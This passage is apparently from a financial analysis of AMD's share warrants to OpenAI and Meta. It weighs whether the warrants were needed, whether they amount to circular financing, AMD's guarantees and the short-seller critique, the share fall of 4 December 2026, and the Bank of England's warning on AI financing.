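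*Tom's Hardware* also noted that Nvidia gives its customers no shares in return for orders, because they line up for its chips anyway. This suggests that AMD, as the weaker supplier, needed to offer something extra. But it also suggests that the shortage of Nvidia's chips was sending customers to AMD, which supports the view that AMD didn't need the warrants.

The timing of the deals favours AMD more than the market in late 2026 would suggest. When OpenAI signed, AMD's first MI450 shipments were about nine months away. In February 2026, Su said AMD was still testing the MI450 and Helios and had not yet sent samples to customers. OpenAI and Meta were planning data centres around a product that did not yet exist in quantity, from a supplier that had never delivered at this scale. Early customers usually expect better terms for taking such a risk.

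The orders may also have helped AMD get supplies. AMD depends on other companies to manufacture its chips and provide their memory, and it has to reserve capacity long in advance. Saxo (2025), a Danish bank, compared the OpenAI deal to reserving production lines years ahead. With a firm order for a gigawatt, AMD could reserve that capacity with much less risk of being left with unsold chips.

### Customers without warrants

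Microsoft, Oracle and Anthropic were all running work on Helios racks by November 2026, and AMD has disclosed no warrants for any of them. The three cases differ, so they don't necessarily show that AMD could have sold its chips without giving away shares.

| Customer | What AMD has disclosed | How much it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Uses Helios; no warrant or AMD investment announced | The best evidence of demand without shares, but the size of its order and its prices are unknown |
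| Oracle | An initial 50,000 MI450 GPUs from the third quarter of 2026; no warrant announced | Some of the chips could be for OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Uses Helios; AMD pledged to invest up to $5 billion | Not a sale free of incentives |

AMD said Oracle's order was for 50,000 GPUs. If each GPU and its share of the equipment used two kilowatts, the invented figure from earlier, the order would need 0.1 gigawatts. That is large by ordinary standards, but only a tenth of the first gigawatt that OpenAI and Meta each promised to buy. This difference in size fits Su's claim that the warrants were for exceptionally large customers.

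Oracle also rents computing power to OpenAI, which had agreed to buy $300 billion of capacity from Oracle, according to xpu.pub. If Oracle bought AMD's chips for OpenAI to use, those chips might count towards OpenAI's warrant, and Oracle's purchases would not be independent of the warrants.

Smaller companies bought Helios too. In August, AMD listed Cirrascale, HUMAIN, TensorWave and Vultr among the companies installing it. But AMD doesn't publish what each customer pays. A customer without a warrant might have received an ordinary price cut, in which case the warrants were only a more visible form of discount.

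Some of these companies may also have bought from AMD because OpenAI and Meta had already done so. A cloud company can be more confident that it will find customers to rent AMD's chips if OpenAI's models already run on them. If this happened, the warrants led to more sales than those in the two contracts.

Switching from Nvidia has probably become easier since AMD signed the deals. According to Eastmoney, Su told analysts in November that one Anthropic engineer had used Claude to get the company's latest model running on a rack of AMD's older MI355X chips in a weekend. If moving software between chips takes days instead of months, AMD has less need to pay customers to switch. Neither AMD nor its customers could count on that in October 2025.

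### What AMD's sales figures add

AMD's Data Center segment took in $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 97% more than a year earlier, but most of that came from products that don't count towards the warrants. Only AI chips count, and AMD didn't expect its AI chip business to overtake its server processors until the fourth quarter, according to Eastmoney. AI chips therefore brought in less than half of the segment's third-quarter revenue, or under $4.3 billion.

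The second quarter is more revealing because the warrants had not yet affected AMD's results. *AMD Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that sales of Instinct GPUs more than doubled from a year earlier. Customers were buying far more of AMD's older AI chips without earning any shares for them. The increase looks somewhat more impressive than it was, because US export controls had stopped AMD's AI chip sales to China in the same quarter of 2025. Even so, demand was clearly growing before the first MI450 shipped.

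AMD's forecasts support the same conclusion. EconoTimes' *AMD expects revenue growth above 80% in 2027 on AI chip demand* (2026) reports that Su expects total revenue to grow more than 80% in 2027, with AI chip sales more than doubling and server processor sales roughly doubling. AMD's earlier target was more than 35% a year, and in August Su said only that growth would be substantially higher than that. AMD had signed both deals by February, so new warrants can't explain why it raised the forecast so much between then and November. Su attributed the increase to customers expanding their plans and AMD securing more supplies.

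The forecast may still depend heavily on OpenAI and Meta. An analyst on the November call put planned installations of AMD's chips in 2027 at roughly three gigawatts, according to Kovar. To earn all their shares before the warrants expire, the two companies would need to buy about 2.8 gigawatts a year between them. At that pace, they would take nearly all of AMD's planned volume in 2027. Buying much less that year would mean having to buy more in later years.

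This is why investors watch OpenAI's finances closely. OpenAI has committed to only one gigawatt, and the December report about its revenue made some investors worry that OpenAI might delay spending on computing. A warrant can make AMD's chips cheaper for OpenAI over time, but OpenAI first has to find the money to buy them.

Sales growth alone can't show whether AMD needed the warrants, because nobody can observe how many chips OpenAI and Meta would have bought at the same prices without them. The whole market for AI chips was growing quickly, so AMD's sales would probably have risen anyway. Su also said in November that demand exceeded supply. When a company can sell everything it makes, an extra order may change who gets the chips without changing how many it sells.

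That shortage makes the warrants look unnecessary in hindsight, at least for chips delivered in 2027. If AMD could sell the same gigawatt of chips to Microsoft for cash alone, each gigawatt it delivers to OpenAI or Meta costs its shareholders about $12 billion of stock at the December price without adding any sales. But AMD could not be sure there would be a shortage when it signed the contracts, and its large early orders may have helped it secure the supply it is now selling.

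OpenAI and Meta would probably have bought some MI450 chips without the warrants, which probably persuaded them to commit earlier and plan to buy more. AMD's published figures are not detailed enough to show how much more. The best evidence would be the prices that Microsoft and Oracle pay for the same racks. If they pay as much as OpenAI and Meta do but receive no shares, AMD probably gave OpenAI and Meta more than it needed to.

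## Whether AMD and its customers are financing each other

OpenAI could sell the AMD shares it earns on one gigawatt of chips and spend the money on the next. Critics call such deals circular financing, in which a supplier gives money, credit or shares to a customer that buys its products. The practice is legal and old. Carmakers lend to people who buy their cars, and few people object, because most buyers have wages and the lender can take the car back. Circular financing becomes a problem when the customer couldn't pay without the supplier's help, because the supplier's sales then make demand look stronger than it is.

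### Four ways to help a customer pay

A supplier can finance a customer by investing cash in it, lending to it, guaranteeing its debts, or giving it shares.

Suppose Marlow Ovens, the invented company from earlier, invests $5,000 in the bakery chain, and the chain spends the money on ten of Marlow's ovens at $500 each. Marlow gets its $5,000 back and reports $5,000 of sales. It now has ten fewer ovens and owns part of a bakery chain. If the chain prospers, Marlow has made both a sale and a good investment, but if it goes bankrupt, Marlow has in effect given away ten ovens and reported them as sales.

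With a loan, the cash moves the same way, but the chain has to pay it back. Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment, lent heavily to its customers during the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. It agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young telephone company that went bankrupt in 2001.

With a guarantee, a bank lends the chain $5,000 for the ovens, and Marlow promises to repay the bank if the chain can't. Marlow pays nothing at first and may never have to, but if it does, it will also have lost a customer.

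With a warrant, the chain pays for its first 20 ovens with its own money and then receives 50 Marlow shares worth $600. If it sells the shares to an investor, it can buy another oven and have $100 left over. The investor supplies the cash for that oven, and Marlow's existing owners bear the cost because they now own a smaller share of the company.

| Form of help | What the supplier gives at the start | What it gets besides the sale | What happens if the customer fails |
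|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Cash | Shares in the customer | The shares may become worthless |
| Loan | Cash | A right to repayment with interest | The supplier may lose the unpaid balance |
| Guarantee | A promise | Perhaps a fee | The supplier has to pay the customer's debt |
| Warrant on the supplier's shares | A promise | Nothing | The supplier issues no more shares |

The last column shows the best argument for warrants. They cost the supplier most when things go well, unlike guarantees, which cost it most when things go badly.

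### Following the money through six gigawatts

No cash leaves AMD under either warrant, but after the first gigawatt the shares could pay for a large part of the rest.

For example, suppose a gigawatt of chips costs $16.7 billion, the figure implied by a $100 billion deal, and OpenAI earns 26.7 million shares with each gigawatt. Each batch of shares would be worth about $12 billion at $452.25, AMD's share price at midday on 4 December 2026. OpenAI would have to find the first $16.7 billion elsewhere, but it could then sell its first batch and need only about $4.6 billion more for the second gigawatt. If it did the same each time, it would spend $100 billion on chips, raise $60 billion of that by selling AMD shares, and still have the last batch to sell.

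This is close to the most the warrant could do for OpenAI, because AMD may have reserved more of the shares for later gigawatts, the price targets rise to $600, and selling 26.7 million shares at a time might push the price down. But even half that amount would help OpenAI a lot.

AMD could have achieved the same result as the warrant by selling 26.7 million new shares and paying OpenAI the $12 billion as a rebate, which people would call financing. The warrant leaves AMD's existing shareholders in the same position, so if OpenAI sells the shares to buy chips, it seems fair to call the warrant circular financing too, at least from the second gigawatt onwards.

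AMD has to deduct the warrants' original value from its revenue, whereas a supplier that invests cash in a customer can usually report its sales to that customer in full. AMD's reported sales therefore overstate demand less than Marlow's did in the investment example.

### What other chipmakers have given their customers

Nvidia has mostly used cash. In September 2025 it announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. In February 2026 Nvidia agreed to put $30 billion into an OpenAI funding round instead.

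Nvidia's original plan to invest in OpenAI came to $10 billion per gigawatt. AMD signed with OpenAI two weeks after Nvidia announced that plan, offering shares then worth about $4.3 billion per gigawatt. AMD's offer looked much cheaper, but Nvidia would have received OpenAI shares for its money, while AMD gets only the orders. By late 2026, AMD's shares had risen so much that its offer was worth more than Nvidia's.

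Cerebras, which makes unusually large AI chips and sells computing time on them, made a deal more like AMD's. It gave OpenAI warrants on its shares, and OpenAI committed to spend $20 billion with it. OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion, so the customer was financing the supplier as well. Marvell, which helps large technology companies design their own chips, has granted Google rights to its shares.

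AMD has also begun investing cash in its customers. In its second-quarter report, it disclosed commitments to invest up to $5 billion. It did not name the recipient, but the amount matches its July pledge to Anthropic. The commitments are "subject to certain contingencies", and AMD expects to make the investments through its 2028 financial year.

On 27 October 2026, AMD said it would also invest $1 billion in Meta, and Nvidia had pledged $3 billion. Dina reported that both companies were buying into a $35 billion share sale, part of a plan to raise up to $95 billion for Meta's AI spending.

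| Supplier and customer | What the supplier gives | Main condition | What the supplier gets besides sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and OpenAI, 2025 plan | Up to $100 billion in cash | OpenAI installs ten gigawatts | OpenAI shares |
| Nvidia and OpenAI, 2026 | $30 billion in cash | Part of a wider funding round | OpenAI shares |
| Cerebras and OpenAI | Warrants | OpenAI buys computing from Cerebras | A $1 billion loan from OpenAI |
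| AMD and OpenAI, AMD and Meta | Warrants on 160 million shares each | Six gigawatts of purchases each, and share-price targets | Nothing |
| AMD and Anthropic | Up to $5 billion in cash | Undisclosed contingencies | Anthropic shares |
| AMD and Meta | $1 billion in cash | Part of a wider share sale | Meta shares |
| Nvidia and Meta | $3 billion in cash | Part of a wider share sale | Meta shares |

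AMD's $1 billion investment in Meta is the easiest of these to defend. Investors ordered about five times as many ordinary shares as Meta was selling, so Meta could have sold AMD's portion to someone else. AMD's money made up less than 3% of the $35 billion sale. The investment looks more like a friendly gesture towards a customer than a way of keeping it in business.

AMD is buying shares in Meta. Meta, in turn, may receive AMD shares worth far more than $1 billion for buying AMD's chips with money it raised partly from AMD.

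### AMD's guarantees and the short seller

The warrants and investments are only part of the help AMD gives its customers. On 19 November 2026 the investment firm Hunterbrook Capital disclosed that it was betting against AMD's shares, and its sister company Hunterbrook Media published a report explaining why. 郑 (2026) reports in *AMD遭机构做空后跌超7%，被质疑循环交易问题* that Hunterbrook put AMD's credit support for its partners at $28 billion. That total includes guarantees on partners' leases, AMD's own leases, and promises to take cloud computing capacity that partners can't sell.

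AMD's filings that predate the Hunterbrook report support a good part of that total. At the end of June 2026, AMD had guaranteed up to $4.1 billion of partners' data-centre rent, on leases of up to 15 years. It had also signed $4.5 billion of leases, at least partly for data centres, that had not yet started. After June, it signed another $9.5 billion of data-centre leases. These commitments total $18.1 billion, excluding any cloud capacity.

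But the $28 billion is the total of AMD's promises, not a forecast of its losses. AMD could lose all of the guaranteed rent only if every partner defaulted at the start of its lease, and its exposure falls as the partners pay. AMD may want some of the data centres for its own work. It expects to either use or pass on to others the cloud capacity it has promised to buy, and its commitment shrinks if the cloud companies find other customers.

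AMD says it may issue the guarantees in exchange for warrants, which would make it a holder of warrants as well as an issuer.

Hunterbrook argued that if Nvidia is the central bank of AI, AMD is more like its Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that collapsed in 2023 because its depositors tried to withdraw their money all at once. The comparison is unfair in one important way, because AMD has no depositors. It had $13.1 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, against $3.25 billion of debt. But the bank's customers were mostly technology companies that got into difficulty at the same time, and AMD's largest AI customers could do the same.

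AMD replied that the report misrepresented its business practices and partnerships. Hunterbrook makes money if AMD's shares fall, and AMD's managers benefit if they rise, so neither is neutral. The shares fell 7.7% that day.

AMD has also started borrowing more. In August 2026, weeks after pledging up to $5 billion to Anthropic, it raised $4.75 billion in its largest bond sale (Stanciuc, 2026, *AMD raises $4.75bn in its biggest ever bond sale*). AMD could have covered the pledge from the cash it already had, so the bonds don't prove that it is borrowing to support a customer. But its total debt more than doubled in the same summer that it made the pledge.

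### Whether OpenAI and Meta need AMD's help

The worry about circular financing is that a supplier's sales depend on the help it gives its customers, which links the companies' fortunes, so trouble at one spreads to the others. AMD's two warrant holders, OpenAI and Meta, differ greatly in how much their purchases depend on AMD's help.

Meta earns large profits from advertising and could spend up to $135 billion on AI in 2026. AMD's $1 billion would cover less than 1% of that. A warrant might persuade Meta to buy from AMD instead of Nvidia, but Meta could pay for the chips without it. If AMD's shares became worthless, Meta would lose a very large discount but still have its advertising business.

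The October share sale complicates this a little, because Meta plans to raise up to $95 billion from investors and so is no longer paying for everything out of its profits. But investors were eager to buy the shares, and they could see the profits Meta was already making.

OpenAI relies on outside funding. At its sales rate at the end of November 2026, it would take in about $50 billion a year. To earn all its AMD shares before the warrant expires, it needs nearly 1.5 gigawatts of chips a year. At $16.7 billion per gigawatt, those would cost about $25 billion a year, or half that amount, before OpenAI paid for Nvidia's chips, electricity or staff.

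OpenAI doesn't have to pay that amount up front. If a cloud company buys the chips and rents them to OpenAI, OpenAI can spread the cost over several years, and the purchase can still count towards its warrant. The cloud company then has to find the money for the chips and trust that OpenAI will keep paying the rent.

AMD's help therefore doesn't affect whether Meta can pay, but it might greatly affect whether OpenAI can. It doesn't yet, because OpenAI has no AMD shares to sell. OpenAI has to pay for its first gigawatt with its revenue and money from its investors. Those investors include Nvidia, AMD's main rival, so some of the money OpenAI spends on AMD's chips may well have come from Nvidia.

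### How the companies' fortunes are linked

AMD would depend on OpenAI even if it had never issued the warrant, as any supplier depends on a large customer. If OpenAI delayed its second gigawatt by a year, AMD would have to wait a year for those sales or find another buyer. AMD expects a small number of customers to keep providing a substantial part of its revenue.

The warrant also makes OpenAI depend on AMD's share price. Suppose OpenAI planned to raise $12 billion for its next chips by selling AMD shares, and the price halved. It would raise $6 billion and might order fewer chips. Lower orders could push AMD's share price down further, leaving OpenAI with even less to spend. This loop is the most serious risk in the warrants, and it gets stronger the more OpenAI relies on selling the shares.

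Meta could break the loop by paying from its profits. It might even buy more chips in a downturn if AMD lowered its prices.

AMD's cash investments also link it to its customers, in a more ordinary way. At the end of June it held about $2.9 billion of long-term investments in other companies. The pledges to Anthropic and Meta would add up to $6 billion, much of it in companies that buy its chips. If spending on AI fell sharply, AMD's sales and the value of its investments could drop in the same quarter.

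AMD has some protection because its customers compete with one another. If paying customers switch from OpenAI's products to Anthropic's, Anthropic may need more of AMD's chips. AMD would be in real trouble only if overall demand for AI fell short, or if several of its customers lost access to funding at the same time. But investors who lose confidence in one AI company often lose confidence in the others.

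### The reply that the purchases are real

AMD's defenders can point out that the warrants reward only actual purchases. In the investment example, Marlow handed over its cash before it had sold anything. If OpenAI ran out of money after buying half a gigawatt, AMD would keep the revenue from those purchases and issue no shares.

The customers are also using AMD's chips. Dina reported that Meta already runs Instinct GPUs in production to train AI models and decide which posts and advertisements people see. Meta was testing its first Helios racks, and AMD expected a wider deployment soon. Companies that ordered chips only to collect shares would have no reason to do this work.

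This is a good answer to the charge that the sales are fake, but a weaker one to the worry about whether they will last. Winstar used the equipment it bought from Lucent to carry real telephone calls and still went bankrupt, because the calls brought in too little money to cover its debts. OpenAI could likewise keep every AMD chip busy but earn too little from them to pay for the next gigawatt of chips.

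Nobody can tell from AMD's accounts whether AMD and its customers are financing each other. The best evidence is the customers' revenue, which is why a report about OpenAI's sales moved AMD's shares so much in December.

### The fall of 4 December 2026

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on Friday 4 December that OpenAI was almost 20% below its revenue target, which implies a target of around $62 billion. The Guardian, quoted in Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026), reported that OpenAI had struggled to increase its sales since September and might soon list its shares.

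AMD's shares closed at $490.43 on Thursday and fell more than 9% on Friday morning. By midday they had recovered slightly but were still down 7.8%, which cut AMD's market value by about $63 billion.

International Business Times attributed the size of the fall in AMD's shares to the company's close ties with OpenAI. That is plausible, but the other chip companies' falls make it hard to see much extra effect from those ties. The table gives the falls just after the market opened, as reported in 新浪财经's *据报道OpenAI未达内部第四季度营收目标，美国芯片股下跌* (2026).

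| Company | Fall in early trading, 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Arm | 8.9% |
| AMD | 6.3% |
| Intel | 6.0% |
| Broadcom | 5.6% |
| Micron | 5.1% |
| Qualcomm | 3.9% |

The other five companies fell by an average of 5.9%, so AMD did only 0.4 percentage points worse. If the warrants had made AMD unusually vulnerable to bad news about OpenAI, the gap should have been wider. Arm fell the most, and its majority owner, the Japanese investment company SoftBank, is one of OpenAI's largest investors. Broadcom is helping OpenAI design a chip. Intel and Qualcomm have much weaker ties to OpenAI, but they also fell.

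Shares in companies that rent out computing power also fell, with CoreWeave and Nebius down more than 7% before the market opened, according to 中财网's *OpenAI收入未达标 AI芯片股集体重挫* (2026). Anthropic was down 2%. Its shares might have risen if investors had thought OpenAI was simply losing customers to rivals, so they seem to have taken the report at least partly as bad news about demand for AI in general.

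The warrants are another reason to doubt that investors were reacting only to OpenAI's orders from AMD. Suppose the report had convinced them that OpenAI would never buy the five gigawatts it hasn't committed to. AMD would miss out on about $29 billion in profit, based on Vivek Arya's highest estimate for Meta's similar deal. But it would avoid issuing about 133 million shares, which were worth $60 billion at Friday's midday price. On these figures, AMD's shareholders would be better off without the orders.

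That estimate is rough, and it overstates the saving if AMD's share price never reaches the later targets. Still, five lost gigawatts do not easily explain a $63 billion fall. Investors may have valued OpenAI's orders mainly for bringing in other customers, or feared that the whole industry would buy fewer chips. The second explanation fits the other companies' falls better.

A single day's trading isn't enough to separate these causes, and there were others that Friday. Besides the report about Nvidia's delayed filing, investors were considering weak November employment figures and the possibility that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, would raise interest rates the following week.

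AMD's shares were also already volatile. They rose more than 13% on 9 November and more than 7% on 3 December, the day before the report, so Friday's 7.8% fall returned them to roughly Wednesday's level. A fall of that size would be remarkable for most large companies, but by then it was close to normal for AMD on a bad day.

The fall is reasonable evidence that investors link AMD with OpenAI, as they do most of the AI industry. It isn't evidence that OpenAI has cut an order, and it is weak evidence about the warrants' effect, because shares in a chipmaker with a large customer in trouble would probably have fallen without any warrants. Measuring that effect would require comparing AMD's shares with those of similar chipmakers after many pieces of news about OpenAI, both good and bad.

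### What the Bank of England's warning covers

Eight days before the fall, the Bank of England had warned about what might happen if investors lowered their expectations for AI revenue. In the bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), its Financial Policy Committee described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The committee was concerned that these arrangements connect more parts of the financial system, which makes losses in one part more likely to cause losses elsewhere.

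The Bank of England's warning is mostly about borrowing. The Bank expected the largest cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). It put those companies' debts and other commitments at more than $4 trillion, including leases, purchase agreements and guarantees that don't appear as debt in their accounts.

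The $4 trillion covers Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). Of AMD and its two warrant holders, OpenAI and Meta, it includes only Meta. Like Hunterbrook's $28 billion, it is a total of what the companies owe or have promised, not an estimate of losses.

The Bank of England was already worried in December 2025, when its *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years. The Bank expected outside investors and lenders to provide about half, mostly as debt.

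AMD's warrants differ from debt because they only require AMD to issue shares. AMD pays no interest on them, has no repayment date, and can't default on them by running short of cash. Its accounts will show a liability for the warrants, but that liability shrinks when AMD's share price falls. A company with $10 billion of bonds still owes $10 billion after its share price halves. In this respect, the warrants are considerably safer for the financial system than the borrowing that worries the Bank.

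The warning's term "opaque" does apply to these contracts, because AMD has redacted their vesting schedules. "Circular" also applies if the customers sell their shares to buy more chips.

If a cloud company borrowed to buy AMD's chips for OpenAI, OpenAI could also earn AMD shares under its warrant, while the cloud company would owe the debt. If OpenAI then stopped paying rent, the cloud company's lenders could lose money, and nothing in the published terms would require OpenAI to hand over its shares to cover the loss.

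The Bank's description fits AMD's guarantees better than the warrants. A landlord or lender that accepts a guarantee from AMD is relying on AMD to pay if AMD's customer can't. If several customers failed together, AMD would owe money when its own sales were falling. The $4.1 billion it had guaranteed by June 2026 is small next to $4 trillion, and AMD could have paid all of it from cash. The guarantees would be a much larger concern if AMD kept adding them to win orders.

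Falling share prices can cause trouble in other markets even when the company concerned has no debt. The Bank warned that in a severe shock, investors who lost money on shares might sell other assets, including government bonds, to reduce their borrowing. That hadn't happened by late November. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week that month, but the Bank found that the effect on other markets was limited.
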